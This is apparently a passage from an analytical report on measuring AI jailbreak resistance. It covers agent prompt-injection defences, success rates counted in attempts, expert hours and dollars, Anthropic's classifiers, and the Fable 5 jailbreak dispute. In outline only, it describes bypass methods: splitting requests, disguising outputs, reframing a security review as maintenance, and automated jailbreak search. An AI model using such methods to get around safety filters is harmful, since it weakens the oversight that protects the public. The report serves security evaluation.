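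The most convincing results come from defences that limit what an agent can do, whether or not anyone recognises the attack. CaMeL plans the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. A malicious email can then supply false information, but it can't add a step to the plan. ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can be traced back to the user. Progent checks each action against a set of permissions. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan first because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most scenarios, so the twelve defences they tested don't represent all those available.

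Ma and colleagues did test CaMeL, Progent and ROPE, and all three largely withstood the attacks. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's usefulness the most. Progent and ROPE reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points in the main tests. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's success rate against Progent was 7.7 percent.

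Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security, retested Progent on a small open model. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. They then wrote an attack meant to trick the language model that updates Progent's permissions, and it succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. They suspect that disguising the request also made the agent less likely to follow it, so the attack may have been weak. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent.

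Restricting an agent's actions works less well when its job requires acting on outside text, such as adding a meeting requested in an email to a calendar. It also doesn't stop an injection that makes the agent write a misleading summary, since the agent takes no forbidden action. It offers little protection against jailbreaks, because these systems treat the user's request as trusted, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

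## AI safeguards rated in attempts, hours and dollars

Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much work it takes to break a defence, but other testers now publish such figures for the safeguards on leading language models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports how many hours its experts needed. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates the cost of a break in dollars. All three figures measure how hard a safeguard is to break, much as a safe's rating in minutes does, and each depends on assumptions about how the attacker works.

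### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts don't affect each other. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives $p$ for 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra complied 1.4 percent of the time on chemical weapons requests, one of the lower rates among new models in the tracker. The last three columns of the table come from the formula.

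| Model and topic | One attempt | Attempts that keep the chance within 10% | Attempts for an even chance | Chance within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 7 | 50 | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 3 | 24 | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 1 | 12 | Over 99% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 1 | 11 | Over 99% |

If people accept a 10 percent chance that at least one attempt succeeds, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards are rated for seven attempts to get help with chemical weapons and three with biological weapons. Halving the failure rate per attempt only doubles the number of attempts the safeguards are rated for. To keep the chance within 10 percent over a million attempts, a model could fail no more than about once in ten million attempts.

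Gray Swan collects its attacks in public contests. If contestants wrote most of them against older models, a new model's 1.4 percent partly reflects a test that used fixed attacks not written for that model.

### Why the average isn't enough

The table assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Gray Swan's figure is an average, and very different safeguards can produce the same one:

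| How an average of 1.4% arises | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1.4% of the time | 13% | 76% | Over 99% |
| Half succeed 2.8% of the time, half never | 12% | 47% | 50% |
| One in ten succeeds 14% of the time, the rest never | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.4% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

For a given average success rate, the formula gives the highest chance of success that independent attempts can reach. The chance is lower if success rates differ between requests, because the attacker wastes attempts on requests that will never work.

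In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put 360 harmful requests to four models ten times each, without any jailbreak, to imitate someone who keeps asking. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 360. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 for none. The test was made up of ten groups of 36 requests. Seven of Grok's 15 were in a single group, the technical questions about radiological and nuclear weapons, and six groups had none. If all requests had been equally likely to get a harmful answer, the 15 would have been spread fairly evenly across the groups.

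It also matters whether success rates vary between requests or between attacks. Someone who needs an answer to one particular request may never get it if that request is among those that never work. But if most ways of asking fail and a few nearly always work, the attacker only has to find one of those few, and after that the average success rate no longer predicts how often the attacker will succeed.

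Success also varies widely among attackers. One tally from Gray Swan covers 4,508 red teamers, people who attack a system to test it. They sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the messages worked. At that rate, 25 messages would give anyone an even chance of at least one success, yet only 1,179 of the red teamers had any. Those who did averaged 133 successes each. Either most red teamers gave up very early or success depended heavily on skill, and in both cases the 2.8 percent rate doesn't describe the typical red teamer or the best ones.

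An attacker who learns can do better than the formula predicts. Kurakin and colleagues set AI agents against Gemini 4 Argon. Judging by their first 150 queries, the agents should have broken about 26 of the 100 tasks in all, but they broke 34. The agents shared notes, so they probably improved as they went, though luck may explain part of the difference.

Testers also define an attempt in different ways. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 percent of the time with a single message and 24.68 percent over a whole conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro the rates were 18.10 and 73.35 percent. The two tests apply different loads. The rate for Nova Lite was about 35 points lower in conversation, which couldn't happen if a conversation were just several single-message attempts in a row, because more attempts can't reduce the chance of at least one success. Switching on reasoning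 cut the conversation rate for Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 points, so a rating for one configuration of a model may be badly wrong for another.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI asks its experts to find a universal jailbreak and records how long they take. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 they had found one for every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

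The best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended topics. The first system took an expert 10 minutes to break, and the second took over seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

The two times measure different kinds of work, though. The expert spent 10 minutes finding and applying an already public weakness in the first system, and seven hours inventing a new jailbreak for the second. Smart-card certifiers would call the first task repeating an attack and the second finding one. Both times fairly describe what an attacker faced on the day of the test, but if someone had published the new jailbreak the next morning, breaking the second system might also have taken 10 minutes.

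The comparison also covers only two systems, with one attack on each. Another expert might have needed three hours or thirty, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher called the change real progress and credited it to effort and investment rather than smarter models. AISI's data support this. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't.

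OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. The jailbreaks kept working through long agentic tasks. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described that model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing.

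### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published figures in both attempts and hours for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with producing chemical weapons.

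The first version of Constitutional Classifiers, announced in early 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would need about 23 attempts on average instead of one or two, and would still have a 99 percent chance of success within 100. Anthropic was more concerned about universal jailbreaks, and contestants found one after it offered rewards for doing so.

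More testing exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into parts that each looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the answer missed it. Both methods worked because the filters checked inputs and outputs separately.

The version published in 2026 examines both sides of a conversation together. Anthropic found that this alone cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased computing costs by 50 percent. The company therefore added a much cheaper first check, a small program called a probe that reads the model's internal activity as it produces an answer and sends suspicious conversations to the more expensive filter. The probe adds little computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made.

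| | First version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% more than before | 0.05% |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

The new version gave better protection at a lower cost to users, so developers can sometimes improve both at once.

Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic expresses this as a rate of 0.005 detections per thousand queries. The rate measures how often people discovered a weakness, not how likely that weakness is to work again once somebody knows about it.

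The totals also work out to one attempt every 31 seconds on average. Either software produced many of the attempts or people made them very quickly, so 1,700 hours of this testing may not equal 1,700 hours of the careful work AISI's experts did.

An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model less useful. In Anthropic's tests, some jailbreaks cut a model's score on difficult science questions from 74 percent to as little as 32 percent. Other jailbreaks lowered the score less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find better ones. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. Their own test didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

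### What FAR.AI bought for $58

Developers usually describe a model's safeguards by comparing the model with its predecessor. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* points out that this shows whether a model has improved but not how it compares with rivals. FAR.AI therefore ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies in June and July 2026.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that attackers can combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations, and another 500 designed by an experienced red teamer, on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

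Running every attack on all 360 requests would have been expensive, so Timm and colleagues tested in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests about a topic, and then on at least 12 of another 24. They ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests about that topic, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of them.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks |
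|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The expert had half as many attacks, so expertise raised the success rate per attack 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. Timm and colleagues found that expertise mostly improved attacks on weaknesses the random search had already exposed. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any model or topic, which might have produced even more universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues didn't put a price on the expert's time.

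An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, so the researchers made a second estimate for someone who stops at the first. The calculation multiplies four quantities:

- the price of one request,
- the number of requests spent on each attack,
- the number of attacks the attacker has to try, and
- a correction for jailbreaks that are nearly the same.

Suppose one attack in 50 is universal and each request costs 10 cents. An attacker who drops most failed attacks after eight requests and uses 103 requests to confirm the one that works spends about $50. Without the early check, testing all 50 attacks on 103 requests each would cost about $515.

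Using their own measurements, Timm and colleagues estimated these prices for an attacker who checks early:

| Topic | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | None found | None found |

The estimated price of a jailbreak depends heavily on the method. A cyber jailbreak for Grok costs $24 by FAR.AI's simple average, the lowest of any topic, but $206 by the second method, the highest of the four topics on which Grok failed. The price is $954 for an attacker who doesn't check early. The ranking of the models stays the same under each method, as Timm and colleagues note, but the ranking of Grok's topics changes.

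All of these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its market price. Contests come somewhat closer to a market price. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading models (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). An unclaimed large prize would suggest that the model is expensive to break, at least for people willing to reveal their method. Someone who could profit more from keeping the method secret might not enter.

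### A price for jailbreaks nobody found

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate a cost per jailbreak. Instead, it worked out how common such jailbreaks could be without turning up in the test, by using the repeated-attempts formula in reverse.

If a share $q$ of all possible attacks were universal, the chance that $n$ random attacks include none would be $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

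$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who tries 1,000 attacks without finding a universal one can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of attacks are universal. An attacker who picks attacks at random would then have to try at least 333 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues put the cost at more than $14,200, which is the source of FAR.AI's headline figure of $14,000.

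This is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker can pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, someone who spent $1,420 would have nearly a 10 percent chance of finding a jailbreak.

The $14,200 figure also looks too high for an attacker who checks early. Dropping failures after eight requests instead of 103 should cut the cost by a factor of up to 13, to about $1,100. The early check reduces FAR.AI's estimates for Gemini by a factor of 6 to 11, but the report gives $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with or without it. It also gives $14,200 for Grok and Gemini on biological threats, although requests to different models don't cost the same. The number seems to be a common ceiling rather than a separate estimate for each model, so it can't show which of the two best-defended models is stronger.

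The same rule applies to Anthropic's hours. If red teamers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 1,700 hours suggests that each takes at least 567 hours on average. That is about 80 times what AISI's expert needed for the second system in its 2025 comparison. But assuming a constant rate is generous, because testers who keep trying similar ideas learn less from each additional hour.

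Some of FAR.AI's zeros may also reflect how it graded the answers. Its automatic graders missed 24 percent of the answers that people had identified as harmful, and 33 percent of those about biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would be recorded as succeeding 67 percent of the time, below the 75 percent threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks. Some attacks still reached the threshold, however. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5.

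### Leaving out attackers who adapt

The main limitation of the $14,200 figure is that FAR.AI ran only static attacks. The researchers say adaptive attacks can work particularly well against the strongest models but would have cost too much to run on so many requests. Their standard is meant as a minimum, and widely available methods can clearly break a model that fails it.

That is a sensible way to identify weak safeguards, but it leaves largely unknown how many attempts, hours or dollars it takes to break strong ones. The rule of three puts an upper bound on how common universal jailbreaks are among random combinations of 67 known techniques. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who invents a new technique or gradually improves an attack that almost worked.

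The two kinds of test gave very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for cyber threats, although AISI had found such jailbreaks in every round before the release, some within hours. OpenAI had acted on AISI's findings by the time FAR.AI tested the model, and FAR.AI tested only chat, not agents with tools, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Claude Fable 5 also got a perfect score, a month after somebody bypassed its safeguards in June 2026.

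Expert attacks can cost less. At an assumed $200 an hour, AISI's seven hours in 2025 would have cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's figure. A tester could include experts by giving several of them the same budget and publishing how much each spent before succeeding. With so few attackers, the result would be less precise, but it would measure the cost of an attack chosen for that model.

### Automation and reuse

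An hours rating assumes that people do the work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can search for jailbreaks, an expert might spend an hour setting it up and leave it running for a week. The rating then falls even if the safeguards haven't changed. Dollars are a better unit because they can include both wages and computing, but the cost of an attack still drops when computing gets cheaper or the software improves.

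A rating in attempts, hours or dollars soon becomes inaccurate after somebody shares a jailbreak. FAR.AI's random search on Grok cost about $3,650 for at least 40,000 requests, or at most about nine cents per request. The first attacker pays $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak, and everyone who copies it pays a few cents per question. If 1,000 people use the jailbreak, the cost of finding it is less than six cents per person.

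A jailbreak for one model can also work on its successor. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test (2026)* reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, worked unchanged on the new version. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time on every topic tested. An attacker therefore needed almost no time or money to find a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the day it came out.

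A developer that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak after learning of it, but it can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. AISI found that attackers can also cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filters.

### The weakest model and the easiest topic

An attacker can choose whichever model is cheapest to break. Of the four models FAR.AI tested on chemical weapons, Grok was the cheapest, at about $102. Claude Fable 5's higher cost deters only attackers who need help that Claude can give and Grok can't.

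That difference can matter if the best-defended model is also the most capable. AISI argues that strong safeguards on leading models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give people time to prepare. In late 2025 it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If the gap were six months, a safeguard that held for six months would have served much of its purpose, because open models would have caught up by then. Safeguards can't delay the spread of an ability that is already widely available.

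In biology, by contrast, all four models in FAR.AI's test resisted every attack. Much of the protection seems to come from filters outside the model. When Timm and colleagues asked plainly for help with biological weapons, those filters blocked between 81 and 100 percent of requests before the model could answer. For explosives, the filters blocked every request to Claude Fable 5, at most 11 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, and none to Grok or Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreak for explosives, so a model's own training can also protect it considerably.

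AISI likewise found that the same model could take much longer to break on biological misuse than on other topics. Developers have worked hardest on biology, and it may be easier to defend because there are fewer legitimate reasons to ask some of the questions. If the whole model were given a single rating, an average over topics would overstate its safety on the weakest topic, and the lowest figure would understate its protection against biological misuse.

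The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed in November 2026 to rate individual jailbreaks instead of models. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system would consider how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The system resembles CVSS, which security engineers use to score software flaws. The ease-of-use score could reflect the difference between finding a jailbreak and copying one, which a single price doesn't. But the forum's system can rate a jailbreak only after someone has found it, so it can't replace an estimate of how hard the next one will be to find.

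## Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the classifier safety margin, which is quite different from a margin of spare strength. Three days after the release, the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The company says the jailbreak produced only borderline help, but administration officials say it gave access to the dangerous abilities that the filters were meant to block.

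### The launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and at first gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. The case for releasing Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on its safeguards.

The main safeguards are filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier detects one of these subjects, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that some of the redirected requests would be harmless. It also began keeping all traffic with the model for 30 days so that staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

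Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, and found no universal jailbreak. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another partner sent harmful requests in single messages, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. That test used fixed attacks, so AISI's partial success in a short time is probably better evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

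Anthropic said that nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks, and that it wanted its safeguards to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale. This follows Schwartau's rule that protection must last longer than detection and response combined, but the launch post gives no times for any of the three.

### Moving the boundary

In this invented example, a classifier scores each request by how harmful it looks and blocks those above a boundary. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 4, and both follow bell curves with a spread of 1. The last column is for an attacker who has found wording that lowers a harmful request's score by 3.

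| Boundary | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Missed after the attacker rewords them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 84% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.13% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.003% | 16% |

Moving the boundary from 2 to 1 widens the margin. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the move stops about two more of them and blocks about 136,000 more harmless ones. That tradeoff looks very poor without an attacker, but when an attacker rewords harmful requests, the wider margin stops 34 more of every 100. An attacker who can lower the score by 5 still gets 84 percent of harmful requests past the strictest boundary in the table.

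An engineer's margin makes no difference in ordinary use, when a strong rope lifts a load no better than a somewhat weaker one and the crew pays only for the extra steel. But the classifier margin blocks some people's harmless requests every day. The rope's margin can also be measured in pounds, whereas Anthropic has shown the classifier margin only as a band in a diagram with no scale. The band is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

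The diagram places requests on a line from harmless to harmful, but an attacker may not have to cross the whole margin to reach the dangerous end. A classifier can judge only how a request looks, and an attacker may be able to make a very harmful request look more innocent than a borderline one. A rope carrying three times its rated load is plainly closer to breaking, but a jailbreak that gets a borderline answer may or may not be close to one that gets a harmful answer.

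Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock:

- A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests inside the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets some specific kind of harmful help.
- A universal jailbreak gets a wide range of harmful help.

Anthropic classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor. It said then that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, though experts were still looking.

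### Three days in June

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only bypassed the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that the separate classifiers were still working. Anthropic also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. By Anthropic's definition, a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous.

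A report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, had much larger consequences. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the research after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts.

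The administration learned of the report and contacted Anthropic on 12 June. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and imposed the controls only as "a last resort". A source close to Anthropic gave a different account in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. This source said that the first call included no details of the problem, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

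At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new leading model. The objection is fair, since AISI had broken every system it tested by the end of 2025, but it leaves open what kind of jailbreak should justify a recall.

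### A filter for the reported technique

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government to train another classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure is good evidence that the classifier works against this attack, but it doesn't measure how long someone would need to find another.

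The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

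Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly because of similar concerns.

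The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris warned in June that nobody could stop the behaviour in Amazon's report without making the model worse for defenders, and she says in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this has happened. Defenders now get a weaker model for some of their daily work, while attackers can use foreign and downloadable models that US export controls don't cover. Her complaint is hard to dismiss because Anthropic itself had described the reported behaviour as routine defensive work before widening the margin to cover it.

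### Whether the margin held

Anthropic's best evidence is a retest in which weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. At least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If Fable 5 gave the researchers nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere, then the margin worked as intended, and the attack got through to requests that Anthropic had blocked only as a precaution.

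Many security experts agreed, and nearly 80 signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that people could reproduce the results with other commercial and open models. Few of them can have checked this against the research, however. Moussouris, who signed the letter, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. The independent support for Anthropic's account of the report therefore depends heavily on one well-qualified reader whom the company chose.

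Administration officials described a far more serious failure, telling FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the National Security Agency reviewed the findings and concluded that someone could remove the safeguards. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and said the rules didn't require it.

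The officials quoted in these reports don't name a task that Fable 5 performed and weaker models couldn't. Anthropic's account of the output is more convincing, because it lists models that other people can test. But Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a better argument for the government's caution. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos 5 was too risky to release publicly. If people could easily remove Fable 5's safeguards, the public would have much the same model that the company had held back. Officials who had just learned of one bypass couldn't be sure that the next would be as harmless.

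The researchers may not have tried to get further, so it also isn't clear that the margin stopped them. The retest provides evidence about what this jailbreak produced, but much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to find a worse one.

The episode can also be read as showing how quickly people test a stated margin. Testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, but within three days of it someone publicly claimed to have broken them, and a private report was alarming enough to bring in the White House. Nobody had settled in advance what would count as a failure, whereas people who test safes know before they start that a six-square-inch hole counts. Anthropic had distinguished narrow from universal jailbreaks by 12 June, but it published its diagram of minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks only on the day the government lifted the controls.

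Early in July, Anthropic also published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as part of the margin |
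| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow, with some false alarms |

The Amazon case is hard to classify even with this list. Finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk, which fits Anthropic's account. Writing an exploit is high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so the one demonstration went beyond the margin if judged by the type of task. It was harmless if judged by what it added to an attacker's abilities, because small models could write the exploit too. Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak allows for such cases by including some ambiguous requests, but a government official who judged by the type of task could reasonably have called the result a failure.

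Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that people had got past the model's restrictions within days. But in *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026), he doesn't regard Fable 5 itself as the problem. He argues that other models can do similar things with better supporting software, that rival leading models are at most a few months behind, and that open models are less than a year behind. The two accounts are compatible, because a filter can fail to block what its designers meant it to block without giving attackers much that they lacked.

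### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic's answer to the disagreement is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a draft it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It gives each jailbreak a level from CJS-0, which is informational only, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

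- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The last two axes separate repeating an attack from finding it, as the smart-card table does. A technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a simple database attack like those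 in common tutorials is CJS-0.

The total sets the minimum for the final level, which people may raise if they think the calculation understates the danger, but can't lower. They might raise it if a jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, had no quick remedy, or became more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak. This rule prevents a developer from lowering an embarrassing result after scoring. It doesn't prevent scores that are too low from the start, and the draft doesn't require an independent scorer.

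If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The same output today would give zero gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

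This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes the scale a poor measure of total danger. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak filters, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would receive lower severity ratings, even though attackers would have more help than before.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak produced no capability gain and would have been rated CJS-0, while the officials' account would have put it much higher. An agreed scale would have focused the June argument on a question that testers can answer by giving the same tasks to other models, though it wouldn't have ended the argument.

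### A narrower margin for biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. People who asked about lab results or symptoms often got an answer from the older model. On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier, which reduced switches to the older model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules that define harmless biology, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

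Moving the boundary alone would have let more harmful requests through, but a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both kinds of error. In the invented example, the average scores of the two groups were 4 points apart, and a boundary halfway between them gave an error rate of 2.3 percent in each direction. If better training widened the gap to 6 points, a halfway boundary would cut both rates to 0.13 percent. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate to compare with the 85 percent.

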